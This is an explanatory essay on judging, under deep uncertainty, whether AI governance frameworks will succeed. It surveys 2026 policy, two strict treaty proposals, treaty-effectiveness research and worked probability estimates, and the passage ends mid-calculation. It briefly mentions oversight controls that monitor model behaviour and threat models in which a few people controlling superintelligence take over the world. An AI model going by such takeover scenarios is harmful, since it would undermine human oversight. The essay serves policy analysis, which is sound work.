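# Acting under deep uncertainty about whether AI governance will succeed

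## What it means for AI governance to succeed, and why nobody knows whether it will

AI governance is the attempt to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence through rules and institutions. It includes national laws, treaties, supervisory agencies and companies' public promises. Much of the field deals with issues like privacy, discrimination and copyright. A smaller part deals with advanced AI, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. The leading companies are trying to build superintelligence, and many researchers and some of those companies' leaders think it could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. A governance framework is any treaty, law, institution or formal commitment meant to keep the development of advanced AI safe.

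The people who draft such frameworks often doubt that anyone will adopt them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) set out a treaty in detail but added that the political will for it did not yet exist. People in that position have to decide where to put money, effort and political influence while expecting to fail, and they have no accepted way of saying how likely failure is.

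### The links of success

"Success" sounds like a single event. For a governance framework it is a chain, and at least six links have to hold:

1. Governments or companies agree on the framework.
2. The parties whose AI development matters join it.
3. Those parties comply.
4. The framework lasts as long as the danger does.
5. It takes effect in time, before developers have built what it forbids.
6. It changes the outcome, compared with what would have happened without it.

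Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a real agreement could be fully kept and still fail the second because it has the wrong members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped frontier AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did nothing about everyone else, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years.

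Compliance with an agreement depends largely on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply. Verification can expose a secret violation, but stopping a party that violates the agreement openly requires sanctions or force.

The fourth link has already failed once in the United States. An earlier executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and Donald Trump scrapped it on the first day of his second term (Aletihad, 2026). "Deal decline" is the term for an agreement dissolving, or losing most of its effect, after it has come into force.

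Whether a framework is sufficient depends partly on when states adopt it. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but will become less so as AI advances. A framework can also hold in every other respect and still make no difference. It may restrict the wrong thing. For example, a limit on computing power becomes less effective if developers learn to get the same abilities with less of it. Or the AI may have been safe anyway, in which case the framework prevented no harm, even if everyone complied.

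Strengthening one link can also weaken another. A vague text is easier to agree on but less likely to change anything. Inspectors make compliance more credible but may drive away a government that will not admit them. So judging a framework by whichever link is in the news, usually the first, would be a mistake.

### What exists in December 2026

The newest American framework is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release.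 An internal team should check those controls, and an independent outside auditor should assess whether they work. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The signatories gave no dates in September but have since set some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The deadline for the board committee is softer: the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task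 force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. The accord covers six American companies and no Chinese ones. Evidence on compliance will start to arrive in January at the earliest.

Other federal measures in the United States are also voluntary or not yet law. A June 2026 executive order lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer takes part, Newsday reported. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and certain systems that might lead to it, and pause advanced development. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists.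 California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

Europe also has binding rules. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more members than the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. It was the first international AI treaty designed to be legally binding. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but excludes national defense. It sets no limit on how capable an AI system may become, so a state could comply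 fully and still race to build superintelligence.

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, whose presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, have met three times in 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Trump said they might work together on guardrails. Asked which ones, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). The September summit in Washington produced a more definite result. Both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, because each country also treats AI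 as a main field of economic and military competition, but they thought modest steps might lead to deeper ties.

At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). One of them, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. That rule covers the use of AI in war, and a country could follow it without slowing the development of AI at all. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips. At the talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation,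 while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to the summary of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States and China now have a channel for talking and a stated principle about weapons, but neither limits how fast or how far anyone may develop AI.

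### Two proposals for a strict agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. It aims to stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states and be the first members of its executive council. The treaty would mainly limit the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. To verify compliance, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than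 the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to those facilities. Since better algorithms could raise capabilities without larger runs, the treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues think interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work could enforce this, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. States outside the coalition would face export controls, then sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort the coalition would act to disrupt their projects. The restrictions would end once conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. One possible test is a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals match what people intend.

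Plan A is a verified slowdown led by the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026 as a detailed scenario titled *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. All AI research becomes public, so that governments can see what developers are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they all then move forward slowly together. The countries also enter what the group calls mutually assured compute destruction, a phrase modeled on nuclear deterrence. The group recommends adopting Plan A and predicts only what would happen afterward. It wishes more people would test policies by writing scenarios. If an author cannot write a detailed and plausible story in which a policy works, the policy is probably weaker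 than it looked. In the announcement, a post also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called the plan plausible enough to aim for.

Both groups want Washington and Beijing to lead, rely on verification, and fear that an uncontrolled race ends in extinction. But Scher and colleagues would forbid research that Plan A would publish, because they worry that better algorithms would keep increasing AI capabilities despite any limit on computing power. The AI Futures Project also worries that a handful of people controlling the first superintelligences could take over the world, and that secrecy makes this easier. The two proposals also have different criteria for success. Building superintelligence in 2040, with several companies keeping pace under inspection, would be a success under Plan A but a breach of the institute's treaty, unless the conditions for lifting the treaty's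 restrictions had been met by then.

Plan A's scenario also takes a lot for granted about the first link. Tóth Csaba, a reader of the announcement, objected that the scenario assumes political leaders will have come to see AI as a race to superintelligence that is inseparable from relations with China, when most politicians treat AI and China as unrelated subjects. Tóth also thought that an alarmed government might simply take over the AI companies, an option missing from the scenario. The objection matters for estimating the plan's chances, but it does not refute the plan, which its authors never offered as a forecast of what governments will do.

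### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

A roulette player does not know where the ball will land but knows every possible result and its probability. Economists call this risk. The founder of a new kind of business can list roughly what might happen, from bankruptcy to success, but has no sound basis for assigning probabilities. The economist Frank Knight called this uncertainty in 1921.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organization RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on one or more of three things: the right model of how the main forces in a system interact, the probabilities to put on its key variables, and the way to value the possible outcomes. In AI governance, all three are unknown or disputed.

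Careful people who share most of their premises disagree about whether publishing research makes the world safer because they have different models of how knowledge, computing power and rivalry affect each other. Tóth's objection is also about models, in this case of how politicians behave.

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The value of any governance framework depends partly on how likely such an outcome is. There is also no track record of superintelligence agreements from which to estimate how often they succeed. The AI Futures Project compares predicting its policy's effects to working out how best to fight a third world war, but says its own problem departs further from past cases.

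Two people could make the same predictions about a treaty and still disagree about whether it would be good, because their values differ. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable and would give up decades of progress toward superintelligence to avoid it. The American government, at least in public, has weighed things differently. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents rejecting global governance as a way to "real AI sovereignty".

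### Probability, conditional probability and expected value

A person can always put a probability on a question, however murky, if probability means a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if a certain bill becomes law. If 30 cents is the most a person would pay for the ticket and the least they would sell it for, their probability that the bill passes is about 0.3. This definition doesn't require a long series of similar bills. But two informed people may hold very different probabilities that AI governance will succeed, with no record to settle who is right. People can still have degrees of belief under deep uncertainty, but they lack the common ground that would make one person's number a guide for another.

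A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. To get it, divide the probability that both happen by the probability of the condition:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose an observer gives a fishing treaty a 0.5 chance of being signed, and a 0.4 chance of being both signed and kept. The chance that the states keep it, given that they sign, is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The observer is fairly confident that the states would keep a treaty they had signed, but still thinks the treaty probably won't be both signed and kept. Arguments about the steps to success often go wrong because one person means the 0.8 and another means the 0.4.

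Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a town is considering a flood wall that costs $2 million. A flood that would do $50 million of damage has a 10 percent chance of happening, and the wall would prevent all of that damage. Building the wall has an expected value of 0.1 × $50 million − $2 million = $3 million, so on this measure the town should build it, even though it will probably never be needed. The town can estimate the probability from flood records and the damage from repair bills. For an AI agreement, people dispute both the probability and the stakes, and the nearest equivalent to flood records is the history of older treaties.

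## Starting from the record of past treaties

The quickest way to get a first estimate of a treaty's chances is to look at how earlier treaties turned out. A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, and that set is the reference class. Suppose a city wants to know whether its new rail tunnel will open on time. If 30 of the last 100 rail tunnels did, the city can start from 30 percent and adjust for anything unusual about its project. But this tunnel will run under a river, and only one of the last eight river tunnels opened on time, or 12.5 percent. The river tunnels are more like the project, but there are so few of them that one more success would have doubled the rate.

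Choosing which past cases to use for comparison is harder for an AI treaty. States have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, most of which have little in common with a ban on superintelligence. Attempts to stop great powers from developing a decisive new technology are much more similar, but there have been very few.

### Measuring whether treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic review of treaties' effects across many fields. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported results in enough detail to combine, his co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International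 Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

These studies measured very different outcomes, from child labor to migration. To compare them, the team converted each result to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of error to expect from chance alone). A z-statistic of 2 means the estimate is two standard errors from zero, which would be unusual if the treaty had no effect. The team then combined the results within six fields. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction, and a few seemed to do harm.

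A z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, and with enough data even a small effect can stand out clearly. An effect described as "consistent" may therefore be small. Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki combined 1,099 estimates from 41 studies of treaties that protect foreign investors and found that the treaties raised foreign investment only slightly.

Hoffman and Poirier's team also compared four compliance mechanisms: sharing information, monitoring, hearing complaints, and enforcement, meaning sanctions for breaking the rules. Trade treaties did well with or without enforcement, but outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, concludes that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.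 The evidence for this is thin, because it rests on two environmental treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, enforcement mechanisms were present in nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental treaties, and none of the other 28.

Monitoring alone was not associated with better results. The review could not test inspections backed by penalties, which Scher and colleagues propose for AI, because none of the security treaties had an enforcement mechanism.

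Treaties negotiated among a handful of countries seemed to do better than those with a hundred or more, which slightly favors starting AI negotiations with the United States and China. Researchers also found the largest effects around the time of signing, smaller ones at ratification, and none once a treaty came into legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the attention and social pressure of negotiations change behavior more than the law does. If they are right, a treaty that has to last for decades cannot rely on them.

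### What the review leaves out

The review estimates average effects, so its finding that treaties worked in one field out of six doesn't mean that a new treaty has a one in six chance of working.

Every treaty in the review had also passed the first step to success, agreement between states, because failed negotiations leave no treaty to evaluate. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports, for example, that talks on a UN plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025 after 12 days without any progress on the text. The review is therefore evidence about how likely a treaty is to work once it exists, not about how likely a proposed treaty is to be agreed and then work.

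Most treaties have never had a quantitative evaluation. The review analyzed 53 of the world's 250,000 treaties, or about one in 4,700, although Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* describes it as an analysis of all 250,000. Researchers chose the 53 for reasons of their own, such as the availability of data. Security treaties are especially scarce, since the group of 28 that includes them also covers human rights, humanitarian and maritime treaties. The review also covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it excluded the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which are the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China.

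It is also hard to tell what effects a treaty caused, because nobody can assign treaties to countries at random, as Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues acknowledged in their research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (2016). A government that already treats its prisoners well loses little by signing a ban on torture, so when members are compared with non-members, good behavior that came before the ban may look like its effect. A repressive government may sign for the diplomatic rewards, which makes the treaty look harmful. Poirier and Hoffman think this could explain their worst result, for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labor and worse human rights practices. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* identifies only one earlier quantitative study of the convention's effects, which found a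 weak benefit for one childhood vaccination rate and none for another.

*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that even when states mostly join treaties they already meant to keep, a treaty may still constrain their later behavior. The review is good evidence against assuming that a signed treaty will work, but much weaker evidence that security treaties do nothing.

### Four precedents

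Because statistics on security treaties are so poor, we have to rely more on individual cases. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, covers attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern missile treaties. States usually compete in military technology without agreed limits. Agreements have tended to hold when the weapon had little military value, the rule was simple, few countries had to take part, and each could see whether the others complied. States gave up lasers designed to blind people permanently, which their armies could do without. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but the states that have them find them too useful to give up.

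In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control the raw materials for the bombs and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan of its own, and by the end of the year the negotiations had failed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two countries' interests conflicted around the world, and they expected very different things from a deal. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957.

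The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for a strict AI treaty, because influential people in the leading country seriously considered giving up its lead to avoid an arms race. It also shows how tougher enforcement can make rivals less likely to agree to a treaty. The American report behind the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts. Baruch added penalties that no great power could veto, which gave the Soviet Union another reason to refuse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by Boudreaux, who argues that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

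Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways in which AI differs from the atomic bomb, most of which make AI harder to control. Private companies build it, it is already very valuable to the economy, and no city has been destroyed to show everyone the danger. A country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from having more, while more capable AI may remain useful with no obvious limit. But they also thought in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their relations are less zero-sum. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, dispute the last point. They consider American and Chinese aims for the world order fundamentally opposed and expect China to cheat on any agreement.

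In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, concluded in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and those that had already tested them promised to pursue disarmament, with no deadline. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the United States and the Soviet Union had tacitly cooperated to bring the treaty about. Most of the commitments have held for more than half a century. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn.

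It is harder to say whether the treaty changed the outcome, because the early forecasts may have been wrong. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sets out the skeptics' view that countries joined because they had little interest in the bomb anyway. We can't observe what would have happened without the treaty, and a companion article, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains that statistics can't solve this problem because leaders' reasons for joining are connected with whether they want the weapons. Kaplow, who studies the causes of proliferation, defends the treaty's record in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022).

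Even on the favorable reading, the treaty is a precedent for only part of what an AI agreement would have to do. It let five countries keep their weapons while the other members agreed not to acquire any. That resembles a US–China coalition preventing other countries from building superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence that the US and China would stop themselves from building it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans an entire class of weapons, and both superpowers joined. The Soviet Union then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992. Compliance, the third link, failed while the first two held. The convention has no inspection system. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

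This is uncomfortably close to AI in one respect. A laboratory can do both medical and weapons research with much the same equipment, and a data center can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. CNAS points out that a state could change its software as soon as inspectors left. Dodge and Hochberg go further and call it a category error to treat AI as a set of weapons to count and cap, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They say an AI model largely wrote that part of their article.

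That is a good objection to a treaty that tries to ban harmful uses of AI. It is weaker against one that limits the computing power used to build AI, since chips are physical objects and large data centers are hard to hide. Cold War treaties similarly limited missiles, which were easier to observe than the warheads inside them. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe chipmaking equipment as one of the chokepoints for slowing a rival, though they doubt that anyone could enforce an agreement through it. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examined cases of non-compliance with nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements, and concluded that any AI agreement would need robust verification and effective enforcement.

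In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, states agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they have since eliminated 98 percent of them, according to *Lessons for COP30*. The protocol restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave countries a reason to join. Restricting chip sales could put similar pressure on countries outside an AI treaty, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But manufacturers could replace the ozone-depleting chemicals with others that did nearly the same job, so a country gave up little by complying. A government that believes superintelligence would bring it wealth and military dominance has no comparable substitute.

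### Estimating from a record with no successes

Three of these four proposals became treaties, and states have largely kept two of them. The resulting rates, 75 percent for agreement and 50 percent for agreement and compliance, are unreliable because the four are famous cases chosen for what they teach. A strict treaty should also be compared only with attempts to make rival great powers give up a technology that each thinks could be decisive. Of the four, only the Baruch Plan clearly fits that description, and it failed.

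Suppose an analyst finds ten attempts of this kind and judges that all ten failed. The observed success rate is zero, but ten cases cannot justify an estimate of zero, which would mean being certain that no such attempt could ever succeed.

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids the problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With *s* successes in *n* cases, the estimate for the next case is

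(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For 0 successes in 10 cases, this gives 1/12, or 8.3 percent. The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, the analyst considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each failure then makes the high rates less likely. After ten failures, the average of all the rates, weighted by how likely each now is, is 1/12.

Jeffreys's prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, starts from a different assumption. It gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1, as if most kinds of undertaking either nearly always fail or nearly always work. Jeffreys derived it from the requirement that the answer should not depend on whether the analyst states the unknown rate as a probability or in another form, such as odds. In practice it adds half a success and half a failure:

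(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

For 0 in 10 this gives 0.5/11, or 4.5 percent. The two estimates use the same data but differ by almost a factor of two, because with so few cases the result still depends heavily on the starting assumption.

An upper bound shows how high the true rate could plausibly be. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that ten in a row fail is (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

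p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.26

If the true success rate were above about 26 percent, ten straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. This doesn't make it 95 percent likely that the true rate is below 26 percent, because that conclusion would again require an assumption about which rates were likely to begin with.

The same formulas show how much depends on which cases the analyst includes:

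| Successes | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys's prior | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1 | 33% | 25% | 95% |
| 0 in 5 | 14% | 8.3% | 45% |
| 0 in 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 26% |
| 0 in 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 17% | 14% | 39% |

The first row shows the estimates for someone who accepts the Baruch Plan as the only true precedent, though a single failure provides very little evidence. The last row shows how the estimates change if the analyst reclassifies one case. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, limited the largest warships of the main naval powers for more than a decade and then collapsed. Counting it as a success because it delayed an arms race doubles the estimate from Laplace's rule and triples the one from Jeffreys's prior. Whether a similar result would count as a success for an AI treaty depends on whether a decade would be long enough.

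All three formulas also assume that the cases are independent and equally likely to succeed, and neither assumption is quite true of treaties. CNAS notes that successful agreements often build on earlier ones, as the cluster munitions ban built on the landmine ban. Failures can also share a cause. If five of the ten attempts failed because of the same Cold War hostility, they provide less evidence than five independent failures would, and the upper bound should be higher than 26 percent.

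### Does advanced AI have a reference class?

A US–China agreement on superintelligence would be a treaty, a security agreement, a bargain between rivals and a restriction on a profitable commercial technology. Each description puts it in a different class with a different success rate, and we cannot tell from the historical data which class to use. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. It affects all estimates from past cases to some degree, but it is less serious for a car insurer, whose plausible classes are large and have known rates, than for AI, where the classes are small and disputed. A skeptic can add that superintelligence is unlike anything states have negotiated over. Leaders might accept terms that no government has accepted before if they came to believe that losing control of it would kill everyone, including them. They might also reject terms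 they would once have accepted if the potential gains looked large enough.

The usual reply is that a poor reference class is still better than none, because it limits how confident anyone can reasonably be. Starting from 1/12, the odds are 1 to 11 against success. Reaching an even chance takes evidence that is 11 times as likely if the treaty will succeed as if it will fail, and reaching 90 percent takes evidence that is 99 times as likely. Someone who thinks November's agreement on "minimum guardrails" was twice as likely if a strict treaty was coming as if it was not would raise their estimate from about 8 percent to 15 percent. The starting estimate also limits pessimism. Lowering it to 1 percent takes evidence that is nine times as likely under failure as under success, so ten past failures do not by themselves justify calling an AI treaty hopeless.

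This reply works only to the extent that the old cases are relevant, which the skeptic doubts, but the calculation can include that doubt. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the ten failures are a fair guide, and would otherwise give the treaty a 50 percent chance of success. Their estimate is 0.5 × 8.3 percent + 0.5 × 50 percent, or about 29 percent. Even if they were sure the treaty would succeed if the old cases were irrelevant, their estimate would be only about 54 percent. Someone who gives the precedents almost no weight avoids this limit but needs another basis for an estimate.

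The history of a failed plan can also show where the effort broke down, which a count of treaties leaves out. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the failure of the Baruch Plan is a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They recommend studying the decisions made during the episode, such as how officials formed their beliefs about the other side and responded to new information.

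## Breaking success into steps and multiplying the chances

A count of past treaties gives a single number for the whole undertaking. A forecaster can also estimate the links in the chain separately and use different evidence for each, such as old negotiations for how soon states might sign, and engineering for whether they could catch a cheat. The procedure is:

1. List everything that has to happen for the plan to succeed.
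2. Estimate the chance of the first step, then of each later step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened.
3. Multiply these chances together.
4. Look for other routes to the same result, and add the chance that one of them works when the main route fails.

For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a museum wants to borrow a painting for an exhibition. It estimates a 50 percent chance that the owner agrees, an 80 percent chance that an insurer then covers the loan, and a 90 percent chance that the painting then arrives in time. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the plan fails, the museum has a 25 percent chance of finding an equally good replacement, which adds 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16. Its total chance of having a suitable painting is 52 percent.

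### A worked estimate from 2023

Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, used this method in 2023 to estimate the chances of a US–China agreement on AI training runs. The agreement would ban large runs that seemed likely to produce powerful but misaligned AI. Compliance would be verified through chip logs and on-site inspections, and members would keep AI chips out of countries that did not join. Guest called the agreement CHARTS, for "Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards".

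The estimate assumes that officials and the general public in both countries have become so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures are possible, though not inevitable. Guest called this a "risk awareness moment". The estimate also assumes a strong push for the agreement by people who work on AI governance because of AI's long-term dangers. Guest thought this push would occupy 20 to 30 of the about 100 people then in the field.

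Given both, Guest put the chance that the United States and its allies would informally agree on what they wanted from China at 60 percent. If they did, Guest gave serious negotiations with China a 70 percent chance of starting. Multiplying the two gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which Guest rounded to 40 percent. Guest defined serious negotiations as talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe, or a point after which nobody could prevent one, came first. The 40 percent is the chance that such talks would start, not the chance of a signed agreement.

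Guest looked hard for data on how often states conclude proposed agreements but found none, so both numbers are judgments. Fear of AI raised the first, while distrust of China and the burden of inspections lowered it. The second is higher because Washington would by then have accepted the idea of a deal. Chatham House, a British policy institute, offers some independent support for the assumption of alarm. It thinks durable AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for politicians than coordinating.

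To estimate how long the negotiations would take, Guest averaged five reference classes:

| Past agreements | Weight | Average years |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
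| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 4.5 years. It depends heavily on the inspection agreements. Without them, and with the other weights scaled up to sum to 1, it would be 3.3 years. The classes also overlap, and Guest measured different periods for different classes. For the inspection agreements, Guest counted from the year a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty until its agreement took effect, but for the multilateral agreements, from the first written proposal to signature.

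Guest lowered the estimate to four years, with a 90 percent interval of two to eight, mainly because frightened leaders would probably hurry. There was then a 70 percent chance that, within six months of signing, the agreement would be in force or countries would mostly be following it informally.

### Whether an agreement would come in time

Guest did not estimate whether four years would be soon enough. A follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre estimated the chance of having enough time at 40 percent or more. It used Guest's figure of four years, although its author had first guessed one to two, and added six to twelve months for inspections to begin.

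The deadline was the point at which limits on training runs would stop being useful. By then, AI might no longer need many chips, have taken political control, or have become too important to the economy for governments to restrict. The follow-up's author thought the economic change could come roughly two years before transformative AI, meaning AI capable of raising world economic growth from 2 or 3 percent a year to more than 20 percent. A review of forecasts put the median date for such AI at 2045, with a 10 percent chance by 2025. The author doubted the early dates, and the 40 percent estimate depends largely on that doubt.

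Guest's 42 percent and this 40 percent should not be multiplied to get a 17 percent chance of an agreement in time, because they rest on different assumptions. Guest assumed that both the public and officials were already alarmed. The follow-up tried to estimate how long the alarm would take to arrive, and considered only officials. Its 40 percent is a minimum, and it has Guest's four years built in, so it is not independent evidence about speed.

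Guest's 42 percent has to be combined with the chance of having enough time given that both countries are alarmed and negotiating seriously. Neither author estimated that chance. If it were 50 percent, and Guest's 70 percent for prompt compliance also held, the chance of a working agreement before the deadline would be 0.42 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 15 percent. Because this figure still assumes alarm and serious negotiation, a forecaster who wants the overall chance has to multiply it by the probability of both, then add any chance of success without them.

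Both estimates are now more useful as examples of the method than as forecasts. The follow-up listed GPT-5 and GPT-6 as future shocks that might alarm officials, and OpenAI has since released both. It also estimated a 60 percent chance that officials would be alarmed by 2026, but the condition is so vague that it is hard to say even now whether it has been met. Trump and Xi talk about guardrails, and a bill to ban superintelligence is before Congress, but neither government has proposed limits on training.

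There is also less time. If widespread alarm began this month and Guest's estimate of four years were right, the two countries would sign in December 2030. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if there had been no deal. On that timeline, negotiators would have to finish near the fast end of Guest's range.

### How long a deal would last

An agreement signed in time may still not last long enough. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, estimated in 2026 that an international slowdown or pause would have a 35 to 40 percent chance of dissolving or losing its effect within five years, with each outcome making up about half of the risk. He said the error bars were wide.

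At the midpoint, 37.5 percent, a deal has a 62.5 percent chance of surviving five years. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, then

(1 − r)<sup>5</sup> = 0.625, so r = 1 − 0.625<sup>1/5</sup> ≈ 0.09

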